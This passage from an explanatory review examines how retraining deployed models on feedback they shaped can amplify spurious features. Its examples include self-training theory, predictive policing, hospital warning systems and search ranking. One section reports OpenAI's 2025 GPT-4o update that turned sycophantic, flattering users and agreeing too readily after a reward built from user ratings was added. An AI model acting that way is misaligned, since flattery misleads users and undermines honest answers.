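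Africa and Mani also ran ten trials on models with 70 billion parameters. Reliance fell in nine of them, and the average change across all ten was a fall of 25.5 points. Larger models may therefore respond differently, but the ten trials started from only two fine-tuned models, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent trials would be.

Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes an unwanted behaviour more common if that behaviour becomes likelier as the score rises, and less common if it becomes less likely. If a model is most confident when it follows the ambience cue, keeping only confident answers would therefore increase its reliance on that cue. In their other experiments, the scores were mostly unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, and models often changed just as much without selection. Africa and Mani suggest that the main cause of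 these changes is the difference between the model's normal answers and the labels produced by the method.

### When self-training removes a spurious feature

Self-training can stop a model from relying on a spurious feature if that feature is not correlated with the label in the unlabelled data. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a linear classifier. The classifier first learns from labelled data in which the correlation holds. It then trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data in which the spurious feature is Gaussian noise, independent of both the core feature and the label.

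The training loss for a borrower with score f is

e^(−|f|)

which is small when the model is confident, whether or not it is right. After each step, the researchers rescale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss just by enlarging every score. They show that this procedure is equivalent to labelling every example with the current model's decision, taking one training step and then labelling them all again.

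Suppose income stability contributes 2 to a borrower's score and postcode contributes either +1 or −1 at random. Without postcode, the loss is e^(−2), or 0.14. With postcode, the score is either 3 or 1, and the average loss rises to 0.21. Training on such borrowers therefore reduces the weight on postcode. But if income stability contributes 0, postcode moves the score from 0 to either +1 or −1, which reduces the loss from 1 to 0.37. Training on these borrowers increases the weight on postcode. Which effect is larger depends on how many borrowers have scores near zero.

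The theorem of Chen and colleagues gives conditions under which this number stays small. The core feature must form well-separated clusters, each with a single smooth peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow. The starting classifier must have a small average loss on the new data, give the core features a total weight of at least ½, and rely little on the spurious ones. If these conditions hold and the steps are small, the weight on the spurious features falls geometrically towards zero. With limited data, the number of unlabelled examples needed to reduce that weight to ε is proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires 16 times as many.

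In a version of the lender's example, the result of self-training depends on how much weight the classifier initially gives to postcode. In a new city, income stability averages 2 for borrowers who would repay and −2 for those who would not, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Postcode is independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the postcode weight starts below about 0.6, self-training reduces that weight to zero, and accuracy rises to 98%. If it starts higher, self-training increases it until the classifier uses only postcode and is right half the time. At the threshold, the classifier is about 79% accurate before self-training.

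If the two groups averaged 1 and −1 instead, even a tiny weight on postcode would grow, although a classifier using only income stability would be right 84% of the time. The theorem's guarantee also covers a much narrower range of postcode weights than the range that works in the first example. It limits the standard deviation of the spurious contribution to about 0.17, which here means a postcode weight below 0.06.

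A classifier with a small average loss can still come to rely more on a spurious feature when it is retrained on its own labels. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the classifier is right and extremely confident about most examples but uncertain about a few. The confident examples hardly affect training because their loss is already close to zero, so the uncertain ones determine how the weights change, and they increase the spurious weight. The theorem therefore rules out isolated clusters and requires examples with intermediate confidence.

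They also tested self-training on coloured digits and celebrity photographs, using multi-layer neural networks. They report that the theory's predictions held even when the spurious feature was not a separate input, and that self-training needed a reasonably accurate starting classifier.

### Why the two theories disagree

Mobahi and colleagues' model keeps shrinking the weaker patterns, while Chen and colleagues' classifier can discard the spurious one. One reason for the difference is that, in Chen and colleagues' setting, postcode no longer varies with income stability in the data that the model labels. But this change alone does not remove the reliance on postcode. If the lender applied ridge self-distillation in a city where its two standardised scores were independent, each round would shrink both weights by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 0.31.

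The effect of retraining also depends on the type of label and the loss. Without a penalty, a squared-error fit to the model's numerical predictions reproduces the model exactly. Turning the predictions into yes-or-no labels preserves the ratio of the weights if all the features are Gaussian, but changes it if the core feature forms clusters. In the example with groups at 2 and −2, suppose the classifier starts with weights of 0.95 and 0.30. Labelling each borrower "repay" or "default" and refitting by least squares reduces the ratio from 0.31 to 0.17 in one round.

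With least squares, the ratio falls whenever the classifier starts out better than chance, though very slowly if nearly all the weight is on postcode. With Chen and colleagues' loss, the same classifier can end up using only postcode. So a starting accuracy that is too low for one loss may be high enough for another.

For a lender, the result of retraining depends largely on where the unlabelled applicants live. If they come from the same cities as the original borrowers, postcode will still be correlated with income stability, and confident labels based on either score will tend to agree. Applicants from a city where the two scores are unrelated would be more useful, provided the existing model already labels most of them correctly.

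## What has been observed in deployed systems?

The lender's numbers come from algebra. Cyffers and colleagues had to simulate feedback on house prices and law-school grades, and Taori and Hashimoto produced their model-written labels in experiments, not in a live service. To find the whole effect in a deployed system, researchers would have to show that

- regularisation made the model rely on a spurious feature;
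- this reliance changed the data collected afterwards; and
- retraining on those data increased the reliance.

None of the cases below establishes all three. The field evidence is strongest for the claim that deployed models change later data. Only one of the studies, a simulation, tested how varying a penalty affects retraining, and it found that the penalty helped.

### Predictive policing

Police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur and sent patrols there. The crimes that patrols discover there become records for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball, patrols the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers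 a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Ensign and colleagues model patrols that are sent to two areas, A and B, in proportion to the crimes already recorded in each. If a patrol discovers a crime on 11% of its days in A and 10% of its days in B, each area's record grows in proportion to its current size, with A's growing slightly faster. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share of the patrols approaches 100%, although A has only 52% of the crime.

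With rates this close, A's share rises extremely slowly. If the urn starts with equal and large numbers of both colours, A's share is only 55% by the time its records have grown tenfold, and they would have to grow about 31-billion-fold for it to reach 90%. Chance matters more when the department starts with few records. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so in one city out of five, at least 90% of the patrols would end up in one neighbourhood.

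Crimes reported by residents weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it, because the department still adds the crimes that its patrols discover. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the discoveries. A crime discovered in A enters the urn with a probability equal to B's share of the balls, and one discovered in B enters with a probability equal to A's share. The more often patrols visit a neighbourhood, the less likely each discovery there is to be counted, and the shares settle at the true 52% and 48%.

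Ensign and colleagues also tested the problem and the correction by running the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, on historical records from Oakland, California. They simulated the crimes that patrols discovered. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) states that such feedback loops had been "noted in the deployment of predictive policing", but these tests show only what the algorithm would do if discoveries depended on patrols as the simulation assumed.

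The urn model also only counts records, with no regularisation penalty and no competing features. It therefore shows that feedback can distort a model without regularisation, but not whether regularisation makes the distortion worse.

### Hospital models that prevent what they predict

A hospital model that works well can distort the data later used to retrain it. Suppose it correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, and the staff save the patient. The hospital then records a dangerous pattern of symptoms followed by survival, and a model retrained on many such records will treat the pattern as less dangerous. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that updating a risk score that already guides treatment can make the new score miscalibrated, meaning its predicted risks no longer match the real ones.

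For example, suppose patients of a certain type have a 40% risk of dying without extra treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors give the treatment when the predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and 10% die. If the hospital retrains only on the latest data, the second model predicts 10%, so doctors stop giving the treatment and 40% die. With each further retraining, the predictions will keep alternating between 40% and 10%.

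In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and changed some outcomes in the next period from death to survival, as if the model's warnings had saved those patients. They then retrained the model and repeated the process. After each retraining, they set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

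In the mildest version, 5% of correct warnings saved a patient. After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm) was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model that had no effect on care. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.48 instead of 0.60, and it was 0.41 when half of the correct warnings saved a patient. Performance mostly stopped falling after two or three retrainings. The study later appeared in a medical journal, and HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports the loss of specificity in that version as 9 to 39 percent.

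Part of this loss may come from simulated neglect. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the survivors whom the model had not flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and specificity starts at 0.44. Saving 5% of the correctly flagged patients changes four or five labels, and neglect changes about four more. The neglected patients have low scores, so the hospital has to lower its threshold a long way to catch 90% of recorded deaths again. If the missed deaths are spread evenly among the unflagged patients, lowering the threshold would alone reduce specificity to about 0.31, compared with about 0.42 without neglect. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms the model even without neglect, but their headline figures include it.

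One model can also distort the training data for another. In a second simulation, using a model that predicted kidney injury prevented some of the deaths the injury would have caused. At the lowest success rate, this changed the outcome in only 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for a separate mortality model, but that model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At a success rate of 50%, it changed the outcome in 185 deaths, and specificity fell to 0.54.

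The researchers tried two remedies, dropping patients whose care a prediction had changed and adding an input that records the change. Neither fully restored performance, and models tended to overfit to the extra input. The researchers measured accuracy but not reliance on particular features, so the simulations do not show whether retraining made any spurious feature more influential. Feedback that prevents the predicted outcome would tend to weaken a feature's apparent effect, as self-negating feedback did for the lender's postcode score.

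### A deployed warning system

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 others and disagreed with 34. When they agreed with a prediction, they were more likely to act on it, for example by ordering tests or starting treatment.

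This is evidence that the model's predictions affect care, though a clinician may agree with an alert about a patient who would have received the same care anyway. The researchers judged that a simulation in which alerts saved 10% of patients was closest to what they had observed. They then simulated retraining at this and higher rates.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. For CHARTwatch, they estimate that a single retraining would change AUC by less than 2%, but the changes would add up over successive retrainings. This effect is much smaller than the fall in specificity that Vaid and colleagues report, partly because the measures differ. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, AUC fell too, but by less than specificity. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*,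 an earlier simulation study, warns that AUC can be misleading under feedback and recommends monitoring the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity.

The Toronto study comes closest to observing feedback in a real hospital, but the hospital did not deploy a retrained model for the test. The study also did not examine which features the model relied on or whether regularisation affected them.

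Hospitals often don't collect the data needed to tell whether feedback has affected a deployed model. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that about two thirds of the studies of sepsis models in use did not report how accurate the models were in practice. Of the three that did, one found that accuracy had improved and two found that it had declined markedly. A decline may come from feedback or from changes in patients or record-keeping.

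### When a penalty reduces the damage

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, study self-fulfilling mistakes, as when doctors withdraw treatment because a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. They simulated this with about 31,000 hospital records, updating the model each year and recording a death whenever it wrongly predicted one. This is a deliberate worst case, in which doctors always follow the model and the patient always dies as a result.

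When 20% of survivors were wrongly flagged at the start, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated quickly. Weight decay and dropout both slowed the deterioration substantially and also improved the first model. Logistic regression, which can't fit patterns as complicated, deteriorated much less than the deep network.

This result and the lender's example, where a ridge penalty adds weight to postcode in every round, could both be true. Adam and colleagues measured damage from false labels in general and did not construct or track a spurious feature. A penalty could reduce that damage by making false labels harder to memorise, while still moving weight from a core feature to a correlated one. The experiment would not detect that shift in weight.

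Updating the model often did little extra harm if the hospital kept all its old data, but did more if it trained only on recent data. Dropping every patient the model had flagged was the most effective remedy on the hospital records. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the three methods for identifying the false labels did better than chance.

### How care made asthma look protective

Doctors' decisions can create a misleading pattern before anyone deploys a model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk. In *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) explains that these patients tended to seek help sooner, and that doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. This care lowered their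 risk of death below that of the general population.

A neural network was more accurate than the other models, but the researchers considered it too risky to use and chose logistic regression instead. If the network had learned the same pattern, it might have recommended sending patients with asthma home. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that a later, more transparent model learned the pattern from the same data.

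This case can be explained without regularisation, because asthma did predict survival under the care that patients received. An unpenalised model with unlimited data would also use it. The pattern is misleading because the hospital wants to know who would be in danger without that care. The researchers noticed the pattern before it could affect patients, so the case also doesn't show a model changing its own training data.

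If a hospital had deployed such a model, retraining might have corrected it. Suppose 8% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% without it, compared with 11% of other patients. If the hospital sent patients with asthma home, 20% of them would die, and the retrained model would predict a higher risk for patients with asthma. Those patients would have died before the model was corrected, and doctors would then resume the intensive care that had made asthma look safe in the data.

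### Prices, ratings and rankings

Home-price estimates are a more direct example of a deployed model influencing its data. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik of the Zestimate, the property website Zillow's published estimate of an individual home's price. The analysis found that the model amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after it had overestimated them. A seller who sees a high estimate may ask for more, and if a buyer accepts, the sale appears to confirm the estimate. By Adam and colleagues' description, the analysis used past data and was not an experiment. It concerns pricing errors, so it does not identify a spurious feature whose weight grew or a regularisation penalty that caused the errors.

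Recommendation systems influence their data even more often, because people can only rate or click on what they notice. Adam and colleagues also cite work by Sinha and others that tried to separate the ratings people would have given without a recommender from the recommender's effect. The estimated effect was stronger in datasets that had accumulated over time with a recommender in place from the start. The data are real, but the researchers had to infer what the ratings would have been without the recommender.

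Search engines provide stronger evidence because operators can change the order of results at random. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on raw clicks may learn the old ranking instead of relevance. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017), Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tested a correction for this on a live search engine for scientific papers. They swapped results at random to measure how much position alone affected clicks, and gave more weight to clicks on results that people were less likely to see. If people look at a position a fifth as often as the top one, for example, a click there counts five times as much.

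Users preferred the corrected ranking to one trained on raw clicks, which shows that a correction can help. The random swaps show that display position changes the training data. The experiment does not show that reliance on position grows over repeated retraining, and it did not test whether regularisation caused that reliance.

Simulations can show what repeated retraining might do if users behave as assumed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a system in which recommending an item raises the chance that a user responds positively by 20%, and not recommending it lowers the chance by the same amount. The model starts out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions settle about 0.2 above the original interests of one group of users and 0.2 below those of the other. As with the lender's current loans, an ordinary accuracy test on current users would not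 reveal the error.

### Flattery in a language assistant

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

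OpenAI said that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Results from its usual offline evaluations and user tests had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release was specifically for sycophancy.

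Agreement with the user resembles a spurious feature because it can earn an answer a good rating without making the answer better. Users rate answers written by the deployed model, so that model affects the ratings available for training its successor. But users may prefer agreeable answers whichever model writes them. Training on their ratings would then make the successor more agreeable even if the deployed model had no influence on what users prefer.

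OpenAI's account describes a reward that probably strengthened an unwanted cue in one update. It does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and it does not attribute the sycophancy to a regularisation penalty. It also covers only one update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, so it can't show whether sycophancy would have kept growing over further rounds of retraining.

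### What a decisive field study would measure

A decisive study would have to vary the regularisation penalty and measure reliance on a spurious feature before and after each retraining. A lender with many branches could randomly assign some to use models without a penalty and others to use models with a ridge penalty. Each group's models would need to be retrained only on data from that group's branches, or the two kinds of model would influence each other. The lender would measure each new model's reliance on postcode before deploying it.

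The lender would also need loans whose outcomes the model could not affect. It could get them by setting interest rates without the model for a random share of approved borrowers. Comparing these borrowers with the others would show how far the model's rates had changed the relation between postcode and repayment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) warn in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that an action that affects the outcome can bias the evaluation of a model, so the lender should also use the randomly chosen loans for testing.

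The study would have to be large. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, λ = 0.1, a noise variance of 1 and feedback of 0.5 on postcode alone, the first ridge model has a weight of 0.225 on postcode. Its rates therefore give postcode a real effect of about 0.11 on repayment. If the lender shielded a tenth of its loans, it would need about 40,000 loans in that round for the estimated effect to be three times its standard error. Detecting the rise in the model's weight on postcode from 0.225 to 0.307 by the same margin would take only about 4,000 loans per round. A study could therefore be large enough to detect that reliance had grown but too small to show whether feedback was responsible.

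Comparing results before and after deployment would be cheaper, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that such comparisons can't separate a model's effect from other trends. Researchers would also have to record whether people followed the predictions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored it. A model that nobody follows has little effect on its future data, so a study of it would find no feedback, regardless of which regularisation penalty was used.

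Hospitals must not withhold care to keep the model from influencing outcomes. Caruana notes that it would be unethical to collect the data needed to correct the pattern that makes asthma look protective, since doctors would have to leave high-risk patients without their usual treatment. A hospital could instead show the model's alerts on some randomly chosen wards and provide ordinary care on the others. Outcomes on the wards without alerts would show what happens without the model, but asthma would still look protective there because doctors would continue to treat patients with asthma more aggressively.
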